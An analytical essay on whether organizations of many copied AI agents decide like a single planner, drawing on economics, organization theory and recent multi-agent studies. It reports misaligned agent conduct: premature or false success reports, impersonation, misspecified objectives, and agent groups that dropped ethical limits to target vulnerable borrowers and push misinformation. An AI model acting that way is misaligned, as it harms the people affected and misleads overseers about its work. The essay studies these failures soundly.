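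A good rule can sometimes replace much of the communication within an organization. In Arrow's example, each manager holds one resource, every unit of the joint product needs one unit of each resource, and whatever a manager keeps back has another, less valuable use. The managers know only their own supplies. Arrow proved that the best rule is for all of them to commit what they have, up to a common ceiling. Suppose there are two managers, each equally likely to have any supply between 0 and 1, and a unit kept back is worth a quarter of a unit of the product. The ceiling is then half a unit. If the managers follow this rule without communicating, they get five-eighths of the extra value that joint production would bring if each knew the other's supply. Arrow noted that the team should compare the value of any further information with its cost.

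### Keeping the planner informed

Defenders of the single-planner view can reply that messages between agents cost almost nothing. But messages also take time, and the world may change in the meantime. Suppose the two agents in the shop compare notes before acting, and high demand turns low with probability *p* while they do so. The promotion then earns an average of

¼ × [10(1 − p) − 6p] = 2.5 − 4p.

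Acting at once on separate signals earns 1.5, so it pays to wait only if *p* is below 1/4.

This problem is harder in larger organizations, because someone has to combine the information as well as send it. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity and measured an organization by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to decide. Adding managers speeds up the work only to a point. If each can combine two reports at a time, turning 1,024 reports into one summary takes ten rounds, however many managers are available. A million copies of Sundar Pichai would not eliminate those rounds, though copies that could each combine more reports at once would need fewer.

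*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a draft by Van Zandt (2002), models managers who have no conflicts of interest but always decide using somewhat old information. The value of an office's decisions is multiplied by bᴸ, where L is the age of its information and b, between 0 and 1, measures how well old information predicts the present. If b is 0.9 per day, decisions based on information ten days old keep about 35% of their value. Managers who worked ten times as fast could use information one day old and keep 90%. Van Zandt found that the best hierarchies are larger and less decentralized when managers work faster, as Patel would expect.

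A faster-changing environment has the opposite effect. If competitors use the same fast agents and the market also changes ten times as fast, the one-day-old information is again worth only 35%. The single planner's advantage therefore depends on whether its agents speed up more than its environment does, and an environment full of automated firms could change very quickly.

The draft also shows why a huge firm need not be a single planner. In its model, when managers cost nothing, putting separate organizations under one central office is always beneficial, so the size of the firm has no limit. But the benefit arises because the lower offices still make some decisions themselves, with fresher information than the centre has. Cheap AI managers might therefore produce an enormous firm in which many choices still come from below.

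### Who would hold the knowledge?

Merging knowledge may be harder than sending messages, because some knowledge is never put into a message. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, since the knowledge it would need is scattered among the people directly involved. Much of that knowledge is tacit, or goes out of date before anyone reports it. Hayek's objection also applies inside a firm.

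In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection in two ways. It can turn tacit know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process far more data than a human executive. They suggest that Walmart's central analysts can now know more about what local customers buy than a shopkeeper would.

Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which local managers do. λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's investment is multiplied when headquarters directs the assets jointly. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that investment's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If local knowledge is no obstacle, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. For a café manager with an α of 0.2, this means joint direction would have to raise the investment's value by more than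 60%, although central ownership can also be better below that threshold. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better when managers own their cafés. In this model, AI moves firms from this situation to the one in which local knowledge is no obstacle.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to the branches. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters often has the tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the branches follow a manual. If AI gave the branches that knowledge, a branch owner could forecast demand and manage stock without headquarters. Both sides discuss who owns and controls firms in general, so neither settles how a firm made of AI agents would work. Still, Goldfarb's reply exposes a gap in the third premise. If every copy knows everything, every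 copy is equally able to decide, and the firm still has to determine which one does.

### Do the agents want what their owner wants?

Team theory assumes a shared goal but doesn't explain how an owner would give one to an AI agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, begin with reasons for optimism. Most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design an agent's rewards so that it never shirks. Agents can also exchange information almost instantly. The obstacles that keep human firms from growing without limit might therefore not apply to AI.

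But Hadfield and Koh doubt that an agent pursues the objective its developer intended. They compare the reward that developers specify in training to an employment contract. Neither covers every situation, so an agent may learn an aim that fits its training but makes it act in ways the developer didn't intend in a new situation. They write that the agents are optimizers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". People fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms. An employee usually knows not to impersonate colleagues even if the contract doesn't mention it, but the café agent in Stockholm did so.

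The evidence they cite is mixed. One group of researchers found that current language models behave much as if they were maximizing expected utility, which is how Allison's actor chooses. Another group disputes the claim that the models' preferences are stable and that people can steer them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it later suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

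These results affect the single-planner view differently. If all copies have the same wrong objective, the organization may still act like one planner, but its deliberate choices would not serve the owner's goal. Unstable preferences would weaken the argument more. If an agent's aims depend on how someone words a request or on what happened earlier in a conversation, two copies with different histories no longer share an objective, and the first premise fails. Experiments on whether agents with one goal act as one therefore test the view more directly than any argument about what copies have in common.

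Copied agents can also share the same mistakes. If 100 human buyers each misjudge next month's demand by about 10%, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about 1%. If 100 copies with the same information all make the same 10% error, their average is still off by 10%. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents could make correlated errors like this, both within a firm and across several. Such an organization would closely resemble a single mind, with nobody to offer a different view. One remedy is to mix models from several developers, but the agents would then no longer be copies, and the owner would again have to make sure that they pursue the same goal.

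### What defenders can reply

Defenders can answer that human firms have all these problems too, since an owner cannot be sure what an employee is optimizing either. On this view, a firm of AI agents only has to come closer to a single planner than a human firm does. Defenders can also say that a developer who finds a flaw in an agent can correct it in every copy, whereas a company has to retrain its staff one by one. This is a fair point about flaws that someone notices, but an unnoticed flaw also spreads to every copy, and a firm without human employees may have nobody but copies of the same model to notice it.

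Patel concedes that a firm can plan coherently and still go wrong. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's idea that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which a market supplies through profits and losses. Planning inside the firm may be much more efficient in the short run, but the risk that it drifts away from market realities grows with the firm's size. He also expects the principal-agent problem to return in a worse form between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI executives would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing.

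One reply is that Patel can grant both points and still claim that the firm acts as a single planner, since a planner can misread its market or deceive its owners. The reply is sound, but it makes the claim less reassuring to the many people who hope for a single planner because they expect it to serve its owners better.

Another reply is to build the market's check into the firm. Patel leaves open whether the board would spend $10 billion on computing to search through possible one-year plans, or whether the firm would run an evolutionary process that gives more money, computing power and labour to the departments that perform best. The first firm would be a planner in Allison's sense. In the second, someone would design the process without deciding which departments survived it, even if copies of the same executive ran them all.

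## Why might many fast AI agents make its choices less planned?

A firm that lets its departments compete for money gives up some of its planning on purpose. Critics of the single-planner view expect planning to weaken even in firms that want to keep it, because many agents act on one another's work faster than anyone can follow. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term miscoordination for agents' failure to cooperate even though they have the same goal. So the critics can accept that copies of an agent share a goal and still predict choices that nobody intended.

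### Are AI agents an organized anarchy?

Cohen, March and Olsen developed the garbage can model to describe organizations with vague preferences, poorly understood methods and changing participants. Groups of AI agents have all three features to some extent, though often for different reasons.

Agents get their goals from instructions, which are often vague. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had hundreds of agents write a web browser. Cursor told the agents to implement the published specifications, and they went deep into rarely used features. Cursor had assumed that the browser would be reasonably fast, but the agents didn't give speed enough weight until Cursor explicitly told them to and enforced time limits. Cursor kept changing the instructions as it learned what the project needed, much as members of an organized anarchy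 find out what they want by acting. Instructions can also ask too much of one agent. At one stage a single lead agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and judge when the work was done. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared success too early.

The comparison with a university fails when a test suite defines the goal. If a browser has to pass 500 tests, every agent can check whether it does, whereas no test can settle what a university is for. But a test suite covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, so a browser could pass all 500 tests and still take a minute to load a page.

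The second property, unclear methods, only partly fits groups of AI agents. Hadfield and Koh write that how and why neural networks work is still largely mysterious, so an agent cannot fully explain its own methods. But an agent could still understand how its organization works, just as a mechanic can understand how a garage works without understanding his own neurons. The way companies build these groups is a closer match. Cursor tried agents of equal rank, then a fixed chain of roles, then one lead agent with nearly every role, before it settled on a hierarchy of planners. Cohen and colleagues had this kind of trial and error in mind. However, a coding agent can often find out within minutes whether its program works by running it, while a search committee may wait years to learn whether it appointed the right dean. Unclear methods are therefore more likely in an agent-run marketing department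 than in an agent-run software team.

Participation is fluid because instances start, stop and lose context. When an instance's context fills up, it has to continue from a summary or hand over to a new instance. Cursor also deliberately restarted agents because long-running ones drifted from their task. Xian and colleagues add that agents are only partly consistent in their assigned roles over many turns. But unlike people, who leave a committee because they have other commitments, an agent has only the commitments someone assigns it. A company can keep an agent on one task until it is finished and replace it with a copy that has the same skills. It then matters less which instance does the work and more what it has been told.

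Cursor's agents of equal rank behaved most like the participants in the garbage can model. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they chose their own work, avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without progress. The volunteers in Odense and Venice also tended to work on whatever was closest to completion. Both Cursor posts are the company's accounts of its own product and include no controlled comparisons, so they show what can happen but not how often.

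### When the last write wins

The order in which agents act can change the result even if each works correctly. Suppose a shop's stock record shows 40 chairs. One agent has to record a delivery of 20, and another a sale of 15.

1. Both agents read the record and see 40.
2. The first agent calculates 60, and the second calculates 25.
3. The first agent writes 60.
4. The second agent writes 25.

The record now shows 25 chairs, but the shop has 45. If the second agent had written first, the record would show 60. If either agent had waited for the other to finish before reading the record, it would be correct. A purchasing agent that sees 25 may now order chairs the shop doesn't need, even though its reasoning contains no mistake.

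Database engineers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) formally defines the condition that causes it. Two agents read the same version of a record and each prepares a change. One saves, and the other then saves without rereading the record. According to *S-Bus*, three common frameworks for building agent systems (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no rules about which agent may overwrite shared text.

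Timing can also cause trouble when agents never write to the same record. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a case on a live computer cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them for the next release. A listed the affected services before B made the copy. B read the service's version at 4.5 seconds and copied that bad version at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad software and would start serving customers at the next release.

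If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the good version. If B had gone first, A would have found the bad copy and repaired it. Instead, their work overlapped and the bad copy remained. A saw it in its final check but judged that it was outside its task. The outcome was fully emergent, since neither agent planned it and it came from the timing of two sensible plans.

Long thinking times make such cases more likely, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out. A tool typically acts within milliseconds, but an agent may reason for minutes between reading a file and changing it. Suppose other agents change the file at random, *r* times per minute on average. The chance that it is still the same after *t* minutes is

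e^(−rt).

If other agents change a file once every two minutes on average, an agent that thinks for two minutes has a 37% chance of finding the file unchanged when it finishes. With ten times as many other agents, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. At the original rate, an ordinary program that needs only ten milliseconds would find the file unchanged more than 99.99% of the time.

As with Van Zandt's managers, working faster makes no difference if everything else speeds up equally, because *r* then rises as much as *t* falls. Having more agents does hurt, and so does mixing fast agents with slow people. If a human manager takes an hour to approve a plan based on that file, the agents will have changed the file about 30 times in that hour.

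Yang and colleagues argue that many failures commonly blamed on poor communication are caused by bad timing. In a benchmark called Silo-Bench, agents submitted their work too early in 37.2% of failures and failed to reach a consensus in 29.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute both problems to badly timed access to shared information, but that is their interpretation, and agents may also fail to agree because they reason badly. The paper's figures from a system called CAID are more direct evidence. Adding agents helped only when they could not disturb one another's work. Agents with separate copies of the code scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and agents without separate copies scored 55.5%.

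### What coordination costs

Database engineers have standard remedies for these problems, but the remedies assume that each piece of work takes very little time.

A lock reserves a record for one agent until it has finished. In the chairs example, the second agent would have to wait, then read 60 and write 45. When Cursor put a lock on the file in which agents claimed tasks, 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without holding it. Locks can also cause a deadlock, in which two agents each hold a record the other needs and neither can continue.

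A queue sends all changes through one point in order. If each agent reads the record only when its turn comes, the result is correct, but only one agent can work at a time. If agents prepare their changes while they wait, they may still act on old information. Cursor once sent the work of hundreds of agents through a single agent that checked and merged it, but removed that agent because it became a bottleneck.

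A transaction treats reading, thinking and writing as one unit, which takes effect either completely or not at all. In the optimistic version, agents work without waiting, and the system checks at the end whether anything they read has changed. If so, it discards the work and the agent starts again. A restart takes a database milliseconds, but an agent may have to repeat many minutes of reasoning. Actions such as payments and emails can't be part of this scheme, because no system can take them back.

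Lyu and colleagues tested these remedies on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources. Without coordination, 13% of trials passed. With locks, the agents finished 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time, and they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. Optimistic transactions were 7% slower than working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A company that relies on either method loses nearly all the speed it hoped to gain from using several agents.

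Many companies may prefer to accept some errors. When Cursor required every change to be perfectly correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor then accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and the system reached about 1,000 saved changes per hour. This resembles Mintzberg and Waters' umbrella strategy, since Cursor deliberately set the limits but nobody chose which errors occurred within them.

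### How much work do agents create for one another?

More agents can do more work, but they can also create more of it. The table below uses simple arithmetic, not a simulation, to show how these effects balance with the figures from the 1972 model. Cohen and colleagues define slack as an organization's resources minus the demands on it. In the model, this is the net energy load with its sign reversed.

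| Participants | Problems | Effective energy | Energy required | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 66 | 44 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 132 | 44 | 88 |
| 20 | 50 | 132 | 110 | 22 |
| 20 | 60 | 132 | 132 | 0 |

Each participant supplies 6.6 effective units over the run, enough to solve three problems of 2.2 units each. An extra agent therefore adds slack if it creates fewer than three new problems in that time, and reduces slack if it creates more. Doubling the staff by adding ten agents quadruples the slack if the number of problems stays the same, but if each new agent creates four problems, the total triples to 60 and no slack is left.

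If problems arise between pairs of agents, they could grow faster than the number of agents, because ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Cohen and colleagues also expected universities with slack and easy access to attract a relatively large number of problems, and a firm with cheap agents may likewise start tasks it would never have given to a person. Some slack doesn't guarantee success, since the small, rich college in the 1972 article stopped solving problems even with 22 units to spare.

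The best available measurements compare the total work agents do side by side with the work they do one at a time. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, optimistic transactions raised token use by 83%, and a method in which agents repair their own work raised it by 15%. If tokens stand for energy, the 44 units in the table would become about 81 or 51, both well below the 132 units that a doubled staff supplies. The tests used tasks where agents were likely to collide, so ordinary work may create less overhead. But hundreds of agents in one firm could collide in many more ways.

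Agents can also waste effort instead of creating problems, as they did with Cursor's locks. If 20 participants get as much done as three, their effective energy is 3 × 6.6 = 19.8 units. That is less than half of what the original 20 problems require and less than a third of what the original ten participants supplied. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a system, MegaAgent, that took 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505 seconds otherwise. The difference probably depends on how much the agents share. Yang and colleagues expect less trouble from timing when agents work on separate inputs, so a firm whose tasks divide cleanly could add many agents before using up its slack.

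### Agents that react to one another

In a feedback loop, a system reacts to its own output, which can amplify or dampen its behaviour. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, another has to set *y* to half of *x*, and both numbers start at 8. If the agents work one after the other, *x* becomes 4, *y* becomes 2, and the work is finished. But if a system notifies each agent whenever the other changes a number it has used, the first agent sets *x* to 4, the second sets *y* to 2, the first corrects *x* to 1, the second corrects *y* to 0.5, and they never stop. Each correction is right given the latest numbers, so better communication keeps the agents going. Lyu and colleagues solve this by ranking the agents in advance and sending notifications only from the lower rank to the higher.

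Agents that resemble one another may also react the same way at the same time. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Suppose 100 purchasing agents read at the same moment that the firm is short of 50 boxes. If each orders 50, the firm gets 5,000. Human buyers would probably notice the shortage at different times, so the second buyer could see the first one's order. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a mix of models, limiting how many agents interact and, in critical systems, controlling whether models update at the same time.

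Errors can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from the results. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining accuracy each time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of the styles, such as a humorous one, made changes more likely, so today's agents would probably lose less when they pass on a plain report. But even losses too small to notice in one handover can add up over several.

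Mathematical models of agents that learn from one another can become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result. Hammond and colleagues report that such chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows, but in early 2025 they knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of fast automated programs reacting to one another is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, recalled in *Crash Cart* that traders were nervous that day, with bad economic news from Europe and few buyers by mid-afternoon. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share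 index.

The firm wanted to protect shares it already owned. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. That rule makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the worst 14 seconds, these traders made about 49% of all trades and exchanged over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

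The program's selling could feed on itself. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, with no other trading. The program then sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute. If *k* is 5, the selling soon fades, but if *k* is 12, each contract leads to 1.08 more and the selling grows. The tipping point is about 11. These values of *k* are invented, but they show how a harmless rule can become dangerous when other programs change what its input means.

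The sale was deliberate, but there is no sign that anyone planned the crash. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, according to passages from the official report in Mother Jones (2010). The program was not the only seller. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Chilton found no single culprit, and later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

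A market is an imperfect guide to how an organization behaves. Traders work for different owners, often profit from one another's losses and have no common manager, whereas a firm can give its agents one goal, hold their orders for review and stop them all at once. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, but an agent built on a language model could investigate why volume was rising when there were so few real buyers. Patel's firm, in which departments compete for money, would be more like a market, although one owner could still shut it down.

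But the feedback in the crash did not depend on the traders having different interests. Suppose an agent in a firm adds support agents in proportion to the number of open tickets, and each new support agent opens tickets of its own. All the agents are working to clear the queue, but they may keep making it longer. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that new rules after the crash required US exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Hammond and colleagues propose similar forced pauses for AI agents in critical areas, and a firm could impose one much more easily than a market can.

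### Speed can also pay for checking

A strong reply from defenders of the single planner is that fast agents also have more time to consult one another. An agent that does an hour of human work in one minute can spend ten more minutes comparing options and asking other instances to review its choice, and still finish in less than a fifth of the time a human would need.

Lyu and colleagues' own method is good evidence for this reply. When one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies the second agent, which judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. In the case of the bad trial copy, agent B would have had to correct a single field. On the ten sets of tasks, this method was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one at a time, and its correctness was within 5% of that approach's. Even a cheap model misjudged notifications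 in only 5% of trials. An ordinary database cannot make such judgments, so agents can recover from old information in a way that the older remedies don't allow. After a major restructuring left their code badly broken, Cursor's agents also had it heading back to a working state within a few days.

The method still requires a good deal of planning. Engineers have to rank the agents in advance, make every tool declare what it reads and changes, and prepare a way to undo each reversible action. Competition may also push firms to use the time they save to do more work instead of checking it. Agents that can consult each other may not do so. Cursor gave its agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it.

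## Do agents with the same goal choose as one agent would?

Agents that can consult one another but rarely do may together make a choice that none of them would have made alone. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a group built on the same model. The comparison is useful only if the single agent's choices are fairly consistent.

### Does one model want one thing?

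In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, the newest from late 2024, to see how consistent their preferences were. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and made each model choose between pairs. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the two options.

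One test was for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices between each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples of options. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1%.

Another test was whether a single scale of values could predict the choices. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

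Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose each variance is 0.5 and *x* is worth 1 more than *y*. The model should then choose *x* about 84% of the time. If *y* is also worth 1 more than *z*, it should choose *x* over *z* about 98% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the values on some of the choices and predicted others, and the predictions got better as models got larger.

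These results support the first premise of the single-planner view, that copies share an objective. Mazeika and colleagues add further support with a test of whether a model's history changes its preferences. They placed long software-engineering logs before the questions, and the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. But this is a mild test, because the logs were about unrelated bugs, whereas an agent that has been told for a week that sales must rise has a history that bears directly on its next choice.

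The consistency also depends partly on averaging over the order in which the options appear. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted values predict choices better. That is a reasonable way to measure preferences, but a company acts on one answer at a time. If two copies of a model compare the same two suppliers in opposite orders, they may pick different suppliers for that reason alone.

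Larger models also acted on their preferences more often. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most just over 60% of the time.

None of this shows that a model will adopt its owner's goal as consistently as it holds its own preferences. No owner would have asked for some of those preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

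### Errors that change from run to run

The "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, predicts nearly the opposite. It suggests that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests the idea on AI models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

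Bias is the part of the error that stays the same whenever the model attempts the task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a purchasing agent should order 100 boxes and attempts the task four times:

| Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
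| 110, 130, 110, 130 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

An agent that orders 120 boxes every time seems to be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that swings between 90 and 110 has no such goal, and its mistakes are more like industrial accidents, in the paper's comparison. In a synthetic environment built to check the finding, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

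This conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues' results than it seems to. They measured what models prefer, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how models get things wrong. An agent can always prefer the cheaper supplier and still misread the price list in a different way each time. The paper also measures incoherence as a share of the error. The agent with 100% incoherence in the table makes the smallest errors, so a model could become more incoherent by this measure simply because it had stopped making systematic mistakes.

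Some disagreement remains, because both papers are about whether a single goal describes what a model does. The evidence so far fits a model that has fairly stable preferences but acts on them inconsistently.

This unevenness matters for an organization even if every copy has the same preferences, because variation between one agent's attempts becomes disagreement between copies. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings and a model adopts each half the time. A single agent picks one reading and can apply it to all five parts of a job. If five copies each take one part without consulting the others, the chance that they all pick the same reading is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Even if the model favours one reading 90% of the time, all five copies agree only 59% of the time.

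### One agent against a group

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents running on the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with ethics. Several of the researchers, including Sohl-Dickstein, work at Anthropic, which developed most of the models they tested.

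Shen and colleagues gave ten of the tasks to a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communications director wrote the final proposal for the client. They modelled the scenarios on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minorities, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. This scenario is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

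The other two tasks went to a simulated software team, in which a project manager divided the work into tickets and coding agents approved one another's code. In one task, the team had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The articles included fake news, which drew more views on average. In the other, the team had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

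Seven AI models from different developers graded the consultancy's proposals separately for business value and ethics. Shen and colleagues converted both grades to a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed the constitution, the public document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and counted views, costs, fake articles and missed cases of sepsis.

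Having several points of view could by itself explain why a group's results differ from a single agent's. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the single consultant the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing. They also allowed the single programmer more rounds of work.

The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude Opus. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from adding up the coefficients of the paper's regression:

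| Task | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| | Ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, groups scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was almost half the scale. In the bank setting, one single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans, and it scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 out of 7 for business. One group proposed concentrating on postcodes where households earn less than $45,000, and it scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

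Refusals account for about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and groups, because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets a high score. The gap was 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale, and it was still 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the groups' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for the single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethicist, but they had instructions to judge what a proposal would do and to ignore how carefully it was worded.

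Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, nearly closed the gap between single agents and groups in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task it made both more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. These results are averages, and in two consultancy scenarios, about a car plant and an election, some Opus 4.5 groups still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

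For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's main text reports gaps as large as those for Opus 4.1, but its appendix says groups and single agents had similar business scores unless they were told to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both in groups and alone. Groups of GPT-5-mini agents often did worse on business than a single agent because they failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models by a rubric based on OpenAI's published rules, they found a difference between groups and single agents in only some scenarios. Copies of a model can therefore choose very differently from a single agent, depending on the model and the task.

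### How the groups lost a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the groups' messages and found two main causes.

One reason was the division of work. When a manager splits up a task, each part comes with its own instructions, and a constraint left out of them tends to be lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or projected revenues did not mention any. A single agent, which saw the whole problem, always considered the ethics.

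The other cause was that warnings did not spread. Some consultants objected by email, but colleagues busy with their own parts ignored the objections and then stopped writing to the objectors. This resembles decision by flight in the garbage can model, except that the participants pushed the problem out themselves instead of another choice attracting it. Objections that did reach the final text often changed its wording more than its substance. The bank's proposal, for example, included a plan to document business reasons for its targeting in case regulators asked.

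In the software team, agents deferred to one another instead. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine for approval. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

Another run of the news task shows how a constraint can get lost on the way. The brief asked for at least 5 million views, with misinformation in fewer than 5% of the recommended articles. The single agent copied the 5% limit into its documentation and ranked articles by

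engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk of misinformation).

In the group, one agent wrote documentation that named less misinformation as a goal but gave the limit as 20%. Another agent wrote the code, which ranked articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

with the highest scores first. Consider two articles that are equally engaging, one with a misinformation score of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The single agent's formula gives the dubious article 0.37 and the reliable one 0.93, if engagement is 1. The group's formula gives the dubious article 0.90 and the reliable one 0.34, if confidence is 0.9 for both. The group ended up with 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views, against 20% and 2.7 million for the single agent.

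The group's formula would make sense for a list of articles for human fact-checkers to check first. The agent that wrote it may have misunderstood the purpose of its part, but this is only a guess. Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work. If so, the group could have produced 88% misinformation without any member aiming for it.

In economists' team theory, whoever designs the members' rules accepts some coordination failures in advance, but here nobody appears to have chosen a rule that drops the ethical limits.

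### Which way the groups leaned

The groups made choices that a single copy of the same model usually would not have made, so the critics of the single-planner view are right to that extent. But with Opus 4.1, groups on average favored business more and ethics less than a single agent did in all three settings. If their choices had depended only on which message happened to arrive first, the differences should have gone in both directions, with some groups more ethical and less profitable than a single agent and others the reverse.

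This result is partly due to how Shen and colleagues built the tasks. They chose situations in which unethical decisions are profitable, and their business rubric gives lower scores to proposals that address a more ethical problem than the client's. A group that forgets about ethics will therefore score better on business almost automatically. But this doesn't explain why the groups forgot the ethics and not the profits. The likely reason is that the group was set up to deliver the client's goal, so a manager writes that goal into each part of the work, while the ethical limits come mostly from the model's training and enter only if some agent thinks of them. An organization's choices can therefore lean consistently in a direction that nobody chose.

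The news task limits what one can conclude from this. Its brief included both the misinformation limit and the views target, so a group that ignored the limit pursued only half of its assigned goal. In the run described above, neither the group nor the single agent met the target or the limit.

The study also doesn't measure how deliberate the choices were. Its ethics score shows only whether a proposal follows a developer's rules. The proposal to target poorer postcodes had steps, deadlines and measures of success, and it followed the client's objective more closely than the refusal did. On the sepsis task, the groups tried a wider range of methods than single agents did, but this makes their choices more deliberate only if some agent then compared the results.

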